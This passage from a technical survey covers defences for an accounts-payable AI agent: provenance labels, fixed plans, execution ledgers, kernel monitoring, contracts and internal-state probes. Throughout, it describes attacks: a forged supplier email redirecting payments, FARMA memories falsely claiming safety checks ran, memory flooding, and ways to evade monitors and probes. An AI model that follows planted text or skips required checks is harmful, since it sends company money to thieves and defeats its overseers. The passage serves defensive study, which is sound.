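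Even if the 33.3 percent figure is accurate, it is too high for payments. If each attempt had that chance independently of the others, a thief who sent three emails would have a 70 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

A warning is more text in the same sequence as the attack, so the model may give it too little weight. A forged email can also contain a competing claim, such as "The finance department has already confirmed this change." An enforced label doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Even if the model treats the email as genuine, the gate checks where 9027 came from and blocks the transfer.

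The gate should read the labels from storage that the model can't write to. MemLineage places them in the prompt between special markers, and the gate reads them there. This is safe only if the software prevents hostile text from imitating the markers.

### Screening by content

Software can also screen the text itself for signs of an attack. *StatePlane* (Annapureddy, Mulcahy and Thamatani, 2026) proposes a gate that rejects instruction-like text before it enters memory, and a rule that retrieved memories count as evidence, never as instructions. The paper reports no test results. A false account number stated as a plain fact could pass the gate and then serve as evidence for a payment.

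According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), A-MemGuard uses a model to work out a line of reasoning from each retrieved memory, then discards memories whose reasoning departs from the consensus among them. It stores the detected failures as lessons in a separate memory to guide later decisions.

This is a poor fit for the invoice agent, which keeps one record per supplier. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, had to skip the consensus check when there was only one record, because there was nothing to compare it with. The company could compare the record with past payments. Twelve payments to 4410 would then make 9027 stand out, but a genuine change of bank would stand out too.

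An attacker who can write many memories can also create a false consensus. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant only a few entries, but fails when an attacker floods the memory with forged entries that agree with each other.

OWASP Agent Memory Guard is an open-source tool that screens each read and write of an agent's memory for injection phrases, secrets and personal data, unusual size, and changes to protected fields. It then allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks the entry according to a policy file. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes a benchmark in which the tool caught 37 of 40 attacks and raised no false alarms on 15 harmless samples.

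Fifteen samples are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A tool that wrongly flagged 18 percent of harmless entries would still raise no alarms in a test of 15 such entries about one time in 20. At 200 memory writes a day, an 18 percent rate would mean 36 false alarms.

The attack results have a different weakness, because the project's own team chose the 40 attacks by hand. The three misses were two access tokens slightly longer than the expected length and a large file just under the size limit. Attackers can read the published rules and design attacks that avoid them, and the project has planned tests of such evasion but not run them. The result shows that the tool recognizes most examples of the patterns its developers anticipated.

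Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, tested both defenses on agents that learn from records of past tasks. The table gives the attacks' average success rates over three benchmarks:

| Attack | No defense | OWASP Agent Memory Guard | A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override of stored experience | 54% | 20% | 22% |
| MemoryGraft, which plants poisoned records of past work | 58% | 42% | 16% |
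| Sleeper memory poisoning | 61% | 47% | 22% |

The OWASP tool did about as well as A-MemGuard against direct overrides but much worse against the other two attacks. Chen and colleagues adapted two of the attacks themselves and were promoting their own defense, which let the fewest attacks succeed in the comparison. The results still suggest that the OWASP tool's 92.5 percent would not hold for other kinds of attack.

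Their defense, ExpGuard, combines screening with provenance. It scores each stored experience using a graph of the actions, observations and files connected to it. With the threshold set to flag 10 percent of harmless experiences, it flagged 69 to 76 percent of the risky ones. Claude Opus 5.5, a much larger general-purpose model given a few examples, flagged 41 to 49 percent at the same false-alarm rate. When the researchers shuffled the graph's historical links but left the text unchanged, ExpGuard became less accurate on all three benchmarks, which is evidence that provenance adds information the text lacks.

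For the invoice agent, the OWASP tool's most useful feature is its protected fields. The company can protect the account number so that any attempt to change it raises an alarm. This check depends on which field changes, so an attacker can't avoid the alarm by rewording the email.

### A draft standard for behavioral history

In *Cognitive Behavioral Provenance and Integrity (CBPI) for Autonomous AI Agents*, Reilly (2026) proposes recording the feedback that shapes an agent after its release. Two copies of the same attested model may behave differently after a week because they received different ratings or saved different strategies. The proposal borrows from behavioral psychology and treats each reward or punishment as a security event that needs an identified author.

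Each record would contain a hash of the situation, the agent's action, the consequence, and a signature from whoever delivered it. A signed manifest would list who may give which kinds of feedback. At the lowest of three conformance levels, an agent only keeps the records. The second level adds signatures and a hash chain. The third also requires an outside timestamp and continuous analysis of how far the agent's behavior has drifted from a baseline.

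Reilly treats prompt injection as "unauthorized contingency injection", in which retrieved content rewards or punishes the agent without permission. This definition could cover a web page that repeatedly rewards an agent for revealing data. The March email fits less well because it gives an instruction before the agent acts. The chain would have to record the resulting change to the agent's memory, but it would hold only a hash of the email, and no rule in the draft would flag account 9027 as bad.

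The draft describes completeness as its weakest property, because feedback through an unmonitored channel leaves no record. It also acknowledges having no complete solution for agents that can change their own memory, such as the invoice agent.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the IETF, not an adopted standard. Reilly, who lists no institution, published the first version on July 26, 2026, and it expires on January 27, 2027, unless a new version replaces it. It is meant to be informational and contains no test results. Other individuals are working on similar formats. In *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules*, also an Internet-Draft, Rampalli (2026) proposes linking memory provenance to a record of each action, which is closer to what the payments service needs. A company can borrow ideas from either draft but can't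 count on other companies' agents to produce these records.

### The forged email with labels

The table follows the number 9027 through the invoice agent, assuming that the gate enforces the rule about payees:

| Event | Recorded source of 9027 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mail program fetches the March email | outside email | the model can read the text |
| Model asks to pay 9027 immediately | outside email | the gate blocks the payment |
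| Model asks to save 9027 in the merchant's record | outside email | the gate blocks the change, or the record keeps the label |
| Agent retrieves that record for the April invoice | outside email, through the record | the gate blocks the payment |
| Nightly script summarizes the mailbox without listing the emails | none | a gate that trusts unlabeled text allows the payment |
| Clerk copies the number into the list of confirmed accounts | finance department | the gate allows the payment |

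For the March payment, the software has to label tool results as well as memories. MemLineage's formal guarantee covers only text that has passed through memory. However, its rules for individual arguments also worked on the AgentDojo tasks, where the attack arrived in a tool result.

The gate should refuse an account number with no recorded source, so that a lost label delays a payment instead of allowing a theft. This rule would stop the payment after the nightly summary. It would not help with the clerk's entry, which has a source the company trusts. The protection in that case is the phone call to the merchant, on a number that did not come from the email.

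The company can look for lost labels before a thief does by sending its own agent a test email with an invented account number, letting the usual summaries run, and then searching the agent's memory for that number. Any copy without a link to the email shows a place where the software drops labels.

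## Checking plans and actions against the authorized task

A provenance label helps only while every program that handles the text keeps it. A designer can reduce that dependence by checking what the agent proposes to do, or has done, against something an attacker cannot write. The reference could be a plan fixed before the agent reads any email, a separate record of the steps that really ran, or limits derived from the job the company gave the agent. The system can then tolerate a model that accepts everything in the forged invoice as true, as long as the check stops any action that doesn't fit the plan, record or limits.

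### Fixing the plan before reading the email

Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes how it works. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program calls a second model, which has no tools, to extract particular values from the untrusted text. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tags each extracted value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

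For the request "Pay today's invoices", the planning model might write:

```
for email in invoices_received_today():
    supplier, number, amount = extract(email)
    account = confirmed_account(supplier)
    if amount <= open_order(supplier):
        pay(account, amount, number)
```

The forged line in the March email reaches only the model behind `extract`, which can return a supplier, an invoice number and an amount. The line cannot change the merchant's record, because the program has no step that does so and the planning model never sees the email. If the planning model had written a program that took the account from the email, the tag on 9027 would identify the email as its source, and the policy could refuse the payment. CaMeL needs these tags because fixing the sequence of steps doesn't stop an attacker from altering the data those steps use.

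The email can still influence which branch of the program runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies CaMeL to groups of agents, calls this "branch steering" and permits it. An attacker can choose among the actions in the plan but cannot add one. In the program above, an attacker could inflate the amount so that the agent skips the invoice, which would delay a payment but not steal any money.

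The interpreter can also fail to track such influence. Suppose a program sets `hold` to False, then changes it to True if the email mentions a new bank. If a thief words the email so that `extract` finds no such mention, `hold` remains False and keeps its trusted tag, although the thief's wording determined the value. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* acknowledges that its system inherits this flaw. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that an attacker may learn secrets from how long steps take, even when the controls on data are strong.

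*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) builds a comparable agent on a formally verified interpreter and tests it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The agent could do some kinds of task only when the defenses were relaxed, though the programmer has to write each exception explicitly. The invoice agent also needs an exception, because the amount has to come from an outside email.

### Planning without seeing the tools

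CaMeL protects the plan from hostile emails. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) also protects it from hostile tool descriptions. The paper shows why this matters using an earlier system, IsolateGPT, where one taxi-fare tool's description made the planning model leave out a competing tool.

ACE stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, after its three phases:

1. A model that sees only the user's request invents the tools it would like to have, such as "document loader", and writes a program that uses them.
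2. Another model matches each imaginary tool with the installed ones. It judges every pair separately, so that one tool's description can't disqualify another tool. ACE prefers the match that requires the fewest privileges. Ordinary software then checks where the data would go, and rejects, for example, a program that passes bank details to an email tool without clearance for financial data.
3. The program runs, with each tool in its own container. A trusted orchestrator carries all data between them and checks that it has the declared type.

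The planning models never read a tool's output, so text in an email cannot change the plan. The company must trust the first planning model, the orchestrator and the containers. It must also label its data correctly, because the flow check cannot detect a leak of financial data that nobody marked as financial. The separate matching does not stop a hostile tool from exaggerating how suitable it is.

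Li, Mallick and colleagues tested ACE on the 1,054 cases of InjecAgent, a public benchmark in which a tool returns a hidden instruction to use another, harmful tool. No harmful tool ran in any case. With the best pair of models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, ACE selected the right tools and ran them without error in 75.2 percent of cases. With a single model in both roles, the rate was between 47 and 68 percent. The team gives no score for an undefended agent on the same tasks, so it is unclear what share of the failures ACE caused.

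The perfect security score also covers only the choice of tools. If an approved payment tool had received the wrong amount, the case would still have counted as secure, and as successful if the tool ran without error.

Some tasks cannot be fully planned in advance. For example, the steps in "Do what the supplier asks in this email" are unknown until somebody reads the email. ACE's language allows conditions and simple loops, but the planner has to specify each branch in advance, and the published version handles one request at a time. This would make it hard to build an agent that investigates a disputed invoice, where each answer determines the next question.

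Routine payments are much easier. The invoice agent does the same job every day, so a programmer could write the plan once as a program, with the real tools, and the finance department could approve it. The company could then hash the program like any other fixed part. This would eliminate the planning model and its errors, and the agent would need a model only to read the invoices.

### Forged memories of completed work

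The fixed program pays only confirmed accounts, but somebody has to confirm new ones. If the company lets the agent add an account once a clerk has phoned the supplier, a thief will try to convince the agent that the clerk has already called.

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* demonstrates this kind of attack, called FARMA. The attacker can write to the agent's memory but cannot see what the agent does. The attacker plants entries that imitate the agent's own log and contain no instructions, only the claim that a required check is complete. Later entries cite the earlier ones as precedent. An agent that imported patient records skipped validation in all 50 trials on each of three models. The attack succeeded about 50 percent of the time against a question-answering agent and a shopping agent, which also had other evidence available.

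The paper's own defense, SENTINEL, scores each entry's wording for signs of forgery. It reduced the attack's success rate on patient records to zero and rejected none of 326 genuine entries. In a preliminary test, however, it gave little protection against an attacker who knew its patterns and paraphrased the forgeries.

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, therefore ignore the wording and check whether the claimed step ran. Their system, PoEM, keeps a ledger that only the trusted software that executes actions can write to. When a safety step runs, this software records the action aᵢ, its subject xᵢ and its position sᵢ, and computes a code:

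mᵢ = HMACₖ(aᵢ ‖ xᵢ ‖ sᵢ ‖ mᵢ₋₁)

HMAC is a hash that depends on a secret key k, so an intruder without the key can't forge an entry or alter an old one unnoticed. When the agent proposes to skip a safety step, PoEM verifies the chain and looks for an entry with the same action and subject. If it finds one, the agent may skip the step; otherwise, the software runs it. A forged note that "a clerk confirmed 9027 by telephone" would have no matching entry, so a clerk would have to make the call.

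The table gives results for reworded forgeries on GPT-4o. The last column is the share of cases in which the agent could still skip a step that had really run:

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate skips preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| SENTINEL | 99% | 67% |
| Detection of unusual entries | 85% | 100% |
| Signed entries | 99% | 100% |
| Always repeating the step | 0% | 0% |
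| PoEM | 0% | 100% |

Signatures failed because the attacker had taken over a plug-in with permission to write to memory, so the forgeries had valid signatures. Rahman and Kim tested their own reproduction of SENTINEL on three styles of genuine log entry. It lost a third of the genuine entries because it dropped the one style that was worded like a forgery. This does not contradict the earlier result of no false alarms in 326 entries. The loss in practice would depend on how the agent writes its logs.

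PoEM's result of zero follows largely from its design, because any skip without a ledger entry triggers the step. The test of a simplified version without the chain or the subject check is more informative. That version failed against a forged ledger entry and against a genuine entry for a different subject, so PoEM needs both parts.

Rahman and Kim also argue that stronger models are easier to deceive. They point out that the reworded forgeries worked almost every time on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but only 44 percent of the time on the small Llama-3.1-8B. Results from three old models are weak evidence for a general trend.

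The check took 1.5 milliseconds with 1,000 entries in the ledger, compared with about 1.2 seconds for one model call. The time grows with the ledger, to 150 milliseconds at 100,000 entries, unless the software records which part it has already verified.

For the invoice agent, the subject of each entry should be the supplier and the account number together. If the subject were only "paper merchant", last year's call about account 4410 would let the agent skip the call about account 9027. The published entry also has no field for the outcome, so the ledger would show only that the call took place, even if the merchant told the clerk that it had not changed banks. The company should add a field for the answer. Entries also never expire, and Rahman and Kim recommend an expiry rule where the underlying facts can change.

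PoEM protects only the decisions that the designer connects to it. If a false memory leads the agent to take some other harmful action, the software that runs that action never checks the ledger. The guarantee also ends if an intruder obtains the key.

### Watching what the agent does

AEGIS, the behavioral attestation system that Li and colleagues built for supercomputing clusters, holds a running agent to limits derived from its authorized task. An operator writes the limits by hand, adapts a template, or has a language model infer them from the task description. AEGIS signs the limits and ties them to the computing job's number so nobody can substitute looser ones.

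On each machine, a small program in the operating system's kernel records when the agent opens, reads or writes files, connects to the network, sends data or starts other programs. AEGIS sends a signed report to a central verifier every second. If there is a violation, AEGIS slows the job, removes its access to files, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials, depending on how serious the violation is.

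The verifier also compares agents with each other. If one agent writes to a file and another reads it soon afterwards, the verifier can flag a possible hidden channel, even when each agent looks harmless by itself. A company with several payment agents could similarly add up their payments to one supplier.

Li and colleagues tested four attacks: instructions in a shared data file, instructions left in a temporary folder by another user's job, a compromised tool, and two agents that smuggle data out together. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, typically after half a second. By then, between 50 and 519 bytes had left the machine. In a controlled comparison, three conventional defenses each caught two of the four attacks, and a monitor that analyzed agents one at a time caught none.

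The test used only four attacks, all written by AEGIS's own developers. In the controlled runs, the limits and the comparison between agents caught three of them. AEGIS caught the fourth, a compromised tool, only with an optional layer that matches known injection patterns, and an attacker might avoid that layer by rewording the injection.

AEGIS raised no alerts during 42 harmless actions in six workflows. If those actions were independent, the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7 percent. At that rate, AEGIS would raise about 70 false alarms a day for an invoice agent that takes a thousand steps a day.

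The verifier used less than 0.06 percent of the processor's time. Programs that only opened or read files ran 24 to 28 percent slower with recording on, but in simulations of more typical work the overhead was 1 percent with 10 agents and 4 percent with 500. The company has to trust the kernel, the recording program, the job scheduler and the verifier.

AEGIS is poorly suited to catching the forged invoice. At the kernel level, payments to 9027 and 4410 both look like encrypted data sent to the same approved service. AEGIS also detects a violation only after it begins, and half a second is long enough to submit a transfer. The company must check the tool call itself to see the payee.

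### Contracts for behavior

Contracts can describe tool calls directly. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes contracts that contain preconditions, rules about the agent's state, rules about its authority, and recovery actions. A single violation of a hard rule breaches the contract, but the agent may break a soft rule if it recovers quickly. For the invoice agent, "pay only confirmed accounts" should be hard, while "include the supplier's reference" could be soft, with a recovery action that fills in the missing reference.

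Because agents are unpredictable, the framework defines compliance with probabilities. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies its contract if both of these hold when the session starts with the preconditions met:

- With probability at least p, it breaks no hard rule during the session.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it obeys falls below 1 − δ, it recovers within k steps.

This describes an agent's reliability but doesn't certify a particular payment. If the agent handles 200 invoices a day, each in a separate session, and p is 0.99, it could break a hard rule in two sessions a day and still satisfy the contract. The payments service should therefore enforce the payee rule before every transfer, and use the probability only to judge how often the agent will cause problems.

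The framework also calculates a drift score. By default, 60 percent of the score depends on how far the agent departs from its rules and 40 percent on how much its recent actions differ from those in a normal session. The forged invoice would hardly affect the second part, because writing a record and making a payment are ordinary actions for this agent.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) uses contracts that define a set of acceptable outcomes instead of one correct answer, so paying an invoice, holding it and referring it to a clerk can all be acceptable. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies rules to the sequence of tool calls, so its contracts can require a purchase-order lookup before each payment. They also state what the agent may assume. In one example, the agent must keep refunds within an authorized limit and may assume that another service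 supplies valid authorization data. If an intruder has changed that data, the agent can overpay without breaking its contract.

Automatic recovery is more controversial. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) objects that if recovery means relaxing a limit after a violation, an attacker can provoke violations until the limit is useless. Bhardwaj and colleagues define recovery more narrowly, as corrective actions after a soft violation, so the objection doesn't apply to a hard rule about payees. The objection is still a good reason to let only people loosen payment limits.

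A company might add a second agent to review the first one's plans. Bhardwaj and colleagues used 18,000 two-agent tasks to test how much such a pair helps. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90 percent of the tasks in which either failed. If each agent failed 10 percent of the time with that much overlap, both would fail together in about 9.5 percent of tasks, compared with 1 percent if their failures were independent. Using a different model reduced the overlap, but choosing one from a different vendor had no clear further benefit. The study measured ordinary failures rather than attacks, but a forged email that deceives one copy of a model will probably deceive another.

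### A certificate for a completed run

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) combines a contract with evidence that an outsider can check later. Its model is unrelated to PoEM, despite the name. It represents a run as a triple (C, T, R). C is the contract, which specifies the principal, the permitted actions, the policy and the period of validity. T is the event stream, a signed record of what happened and which event led to which. R is the replay context, which holds what a verifier needs to repeat the run, such as software versions, random seeds and saved tool results.

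A run is valid under this condition:

PoE(C, T, R) = 1 ⇔ WF ∧ I₁ ∧ I₂ ∧ I₃ ∧ I₄ ∧ I₅ₐ

WF means that the record is well formed. The other terms are:

- I₁: The run starts with a signed approval under a current contract that nobody has revoked.
- I₂: Before each action with a lasting effect, a gateway signed a decision that allows it.
- I₃: No lasting effect follows a refusal in the same branch of the run.
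- I₄: The record's hashes, signatures and order are intact.
- I₅ₐ: The inputs declared for each event match the replay context.

The system issues a certificate only if all these conditions hold, the run can be repeated where the policy requires it, and the decision to certify is already in the record.

Rhodes and Kang prove that a certificate can be false only if a signature or hash is broken or the installation fails, such as through an unrecorded effect, an undeclared input or a faulty clock. The company must also trust the gateway and the recorder. To prevent unrecorded effects, only one component, the effector, holds the credentials for lasting changes, and it must wait for the recorder's acknowledgment before making each one. The invoice agent's model would propose payments but have no access to the payments service.

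A prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, equal to 66 percent of the running time of a trivial task but only 4 percent for a batch of 50 such tasks run in parallel. A typical record took up 1.1 kilobytes, but the saved inputs could need 10 to 100 times more space. The validator accepted every unaltered record and rejected all 10,000 altered records and all 10,000 attempts to bypass the gateway. Rhodes and Kang, who work for AlphaBitCore, say that these results follow from the design and confirm only that the mechanism works.

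The certificate arrives after the payment, so it is useful for audits and for deciding whether the next job may start. The gateway's decision can stop a theft, provided the contract limits payments to confirmed accounts.

### The wrong amount to the right account

Suppose the company orders 100 cartons of paper from the merchant for 5,000 dollars. The merchant delivers 80 cartons, worth 4,000 dollars, but the invoice asks for 5,000. The table compares this overpayment with the original fraud, assuming that the company has written the rules about payees and purchase orders into every design that can enforce them:

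| Check | 5,000 dollars to 9027 | 5,000 dollars to 4410 when 4,000 is due |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | uses 4410 instead | pays |
| PoEM | requires a call before the account changes | does not apply |
| AEGIS | probably raises no alert | probably raises no alert |
| Behavioral contract | breach | compliant |
| Proof of Execution | gateway refuses | valid certificate |

The overpayment satisfies every rule because the purchase order permits up to 5,000 dollars. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) formally describes the underlying problem, which is that a recorded spending limit correctly describes several different amounts. Rhodes and Kang also acknowledge that their certificate does not establish whether an authorized action is wise.

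The company can close this gap by also comparing each invoice with the warehouse's delivery record. But if a warehouse clerk enters 100 cartons instead of 80, the overpayment passes again. Each additional rule needs another record that the attacker can't write to, and people who keep it accurate.

### When a limit on the loss is enough

A payments service may accept this weakness because it can calculate the largest possible loss. Suppose the company has open orders worth $500,000 and has received goods worth $420,000. If every payment must go to a confirmed account and stay within an open order, the agent can overpay by at most $80,000, whatever it has read. That money would go to suppliers the company knows and can ask for a refund, whereas without the rule about payees it could all go to a thief.

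This guarantee is weaker than proof that the agent is following its principal's wishes, but ordinary software can enforce it. The company can reduce the maximum loss by setting tighter limits. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* supports erring toward tighter limits, because a person can release a payment that the software wrongly blocked but may be unable to reverse a fraudulent one.

The calculation is valid only if the limits apply to totals. If the service compares each payment with the original order, an agent could pay the same 5,000 dollars ten times. The service must subtract every payment from the order's remaining balance, count payments by all the company's agents, and keep the balance where restoring an agent's memory cannot reset it. A spending limit does not prevent harms that have no balance to track, such as an agent emailing the supplier list to a stranger, so the company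 needs a separate rule about where data may go.

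## Looking for manipulation inside the model

A spending limit caps the loss but doesn't show whether anyone has deceived the model. To detect the deception, the company would have to look at the computation that turns the context into a tool call.

That computation could provide evidence about whether the approved model produced the output and whether the model was following its principal at the time. These questions are easy to confuse because researchers study both by reading the model's internal state, but the evidence on the first question is much stronger.

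### Proving which model ran

A company that runs an open-weight model itself can check the model against a hash of its weights. A business that runs the model for others may charge for a large model and answer with a small one. Developers publish model cards, but Otsuka and colleagues note that a card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Different models compute different hidden states from the same text, and Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SVIP*, use this difference to identify the model. Their protocol involves a customer, a provider that runs the model, and a platform that connects them and trains the check:

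1. The platform gives the customer a secret s and gives the provider only an encoded form of it, t(s).
2. The provider runs the model on the prompt x and takes the hidden states h(x) from the last layer.
3. A small network g compresses t(s) and h(x) into a vector z of about 4 kilobytes, which the provider returns with the answer.
4. The customer's software uses another small network, f, to predict a label from z. It also computes the correct label y(x, s) directly from the prompt and the secret.
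5. The software accepts the result if the two labels are close enough:

‖f(z) − y(x, s)‖ < η

The platform trains f and g only on hidden states from the promised model, so they predict poorly when the hidden states come from another model. If there were no secret, a provider could compute the correct label and invent a matching vector without running any model. Secrets become less effective with use, so the platform has to replace each one after roughly 400 to 600 prompts and retrain the networks after about 200,000 secrets.

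Sun and colleagues tested the check with five promised models of 13 to 70 billion parameters and six substitutes of at most 7 billion. It wrongly rejected the promised model in 3.0 to 4.4 percent of queries and accepted a substitute in at most 2.4 percent. A lightly retrained copy of the promised model would presumably be harder to detect than these smaller substitutes.

At a thousand model calls a day, an honest provider would fail about 35 checks. Sun and colleagues therefore judge a provider by the share of checks it passes over many queries. If both error rates are below 5 percent, 30 independent queries reduce the chance of either mistake to less than one in 100,000. This can catch a provider that routinely cheats, but not one that swaps the model for a single payment.

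A cryptographic proof avoids these statistical errors but takes much longer. zkLLM produces a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model performed the computation. Sun and colleagues report that, for Llama-2-13B, zkLLM took 803 seconds to generate one proof and 3.95 seconds to verify it. SVIP took 0.0017 seconds on the provider's side and 0.0056 seconds on the customer's. Proving the invoice agent's thousand daily calls one after another with zkLLM would take more than nine days. If the company trusts the hardware, a TEE, as in Omega, is a compromise that is much faster than zkLLM.

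If the approved model reads the forged March invoice and asks to pay 9027, SVIP accepts the result. The hidden states come from the right model, and the customer's software computes the correct label from the same prompt, including the forged line. A zkLLM proof would also be valid. Both methods take the prompt as given, so neither detects a poisoned context.

### Tracing influence through attention

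A detector has to look for signs that the email has changed the model's task. One possible sign is a shift in attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes Attention Tracker as raising an alarm when attention moves from the user's task toward injected text.

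*MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to hostile tool descriptions. For example, the description of the purchase-order tool could contain an instruction to change the payee whenever the model makes a payment. The model would then call the genuine payment tool with the changed payee, and the purchase-order tool would never run.

MindGuard divides the context into the user's request, each tool's description and each earlier result. It divides the new call into the tool's name and its arguments. It first discards "attention sinks", tokens that attract attention whatever they mean. For each piece of context and each part of the call, it then adds up the squares of the remaining attention scores to get a weight w. For every tool that the model did not call, it computes a ratio:

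α = w(uncalled tool) / [w(user's request) + w(called tool)]

If α exceeds a threshold τ, MindGuard flags the call and names the uncalled tool as the source. For example, if the purchase-order description has a weight of 0.5, the user's request 0.3 and the payment tool 0.2, then α is 1.

The method needs no training on attacks. Wang and colleagues tested it on MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, and on clean examples from another dataset, ToolACE. These are the results for Qwen3-8B with written reasoning turned off:

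| Threshold τ | Poisoned calls detected | False alarms when a hostile description had no effect | False alarms in clean contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 38.9% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The test had only 68 poisoned calls for this model, and the strictest setting missed six of them. There were no false alarms in 479 clean cases, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. With written reasoning on, the strictest setting detected 87.4 percent of 289 poisoned calls. When MindGuard detected an attack, it identified the right tool 98.6 percent of the time on average across all the models tested. It added less than a second per call.

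Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker could hardly change a decision without attracting the model's attention, but they acknowledge that attention is not strictly causal, and they did not test attacks designed to avoid it. They also prove that any call that passes the check meets their definition of "decision-level security". That definition relies on the same attention weights as the check, so the proof does not rule out influence from a hostile source.

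MindGuard's standard ratio would not catch the March email, because it covers tool descriptions and the email is the result of a tool call. The company could add a rule against a strong link from an email to the payee. That rule would not help in April, when the model would copy 9027 from the supplier record, the correct place to look for an account number. Attention can show that the number came from the record, but only a provenance label can show that the record came from an email.

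### A probe for injected text

Hidden states can also serve as a warning signal. Some of the strongest results come from Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. (This is a different team from the one that developed MINJA.) Their detector is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in one hidden state:

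p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state just before the model begins its reply, w and b are learned during training, and σ converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A high score means the latest tool result probably contains an injection, whether or not the model will follow it.

The training data came from AgentDojo. The team ran agents in 92 combinations of application, attack and standing instructions, and trained the probe on eight of them. The hardest test used 16 combinations in which the application, the attack and the instructions were all new to the probe. For the model GLM-5.2, this split gave 25,271 training examples and 22,691 test examples.

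The team reports AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the hardest test, the probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979 across eight open-weight models, the largest being Kimi-K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters. These figures are slightly inflated because the team reported the layer that scored best on that same test. The Qwen3-8B probe also reached 0.965 on examples from two other benchmarks.

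The probe held up against two adaptive attacks. In one, a language model kept rewriting the injection until it fooled the agent, and the probe scored 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. In the other, the injected text included an instruction not to represent any awareness of the attack, and the probe scored 1.000 and 0.956. However, the first attack selected injections that fooled the agent, not the probe. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) points out that an attacker who knows about a probe can also optimize text to make the hidden states look harmless.

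### False alarms and shortcuts

A company can't tell from AUROC how many harmless emails a probe would flag. Kale and Vishwanath used Dong and colleagues' method to train probes on six open-weight models and found that this number could be very high.

The problem begins with the AgentDojo benchmark, where injections arrive at predictable moments in the conversation and usually make the tool result longer. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. It scored 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test without access to the model. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) had raised a similar concern about a probe for a web agent.

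Dong and colleagues had considered such shortcuts. They reasoned that a probe that relied on them would do worse in new settings than in the training settings, and found that this gap narrowed as they added training data. But position in the conversation is a shortcut that works in both, so a probe that relied on it would show no gap.

Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with harmless cases at the same point in the same task. They also trained a new probe with some of these cases added to its data. The table shows how many harmless cases each probe flagged at a threshold of 0.5, as medians over the six models:

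| Harmless case | Standard probe, familiar applications | New probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | New probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment without the injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |

The new probe also uses a slightly different classifier, but most of the improvement came from the data. With a stricter threshold, set to flag 1 percent of normal tool results in the training applications, the new probe caught 95 percent of the attacks that had fooled the agent in familiar applications and 82 percent in new ones. The standard probe caught 79 percent in familiar applications and 80 percent in new ones.

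The last row of the table matters most for accounts payable, because invoices are full of instructions to people, such as "Please quote the invoice number with your payment." Another weakness of the AgentDojo benchmark is that its banking tasks all use the same attacker's bank account. Kale and Vishwanath acknowledge that a probe may partly be recognizing that account, whereas a real thief would use a different one.

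Better training data can't remove every error. A genuine change-of-bank notice and a forged one may differ only in the account number, and a probe that reads the model's hidden states has no more information than the model about who owns the account.

### Whether the attack is working

An agent can read an injection and ignore it, so detecting hostile text doesn't show that the agent is following it. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five methods of reading a model's internal state on attacks that worked and attacks that failed. They used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts on each of two open-weight models. The table gives AUROC for three of the methods. PIShield is a linear classifier trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones.

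| Detector | Qwen, attacks that worked | Qwen, attacks that failed | Gemma, attacks that worked | Gemma, attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Dong and colleagues' probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield detected failed attacks better than successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognize and therefore refuse, while a subtle one may leave a weaker trace and do more damage. Attention Tracker measures how much the model draws on untrusted text as it prepares its answer, which is closer to the information the payments service needs.

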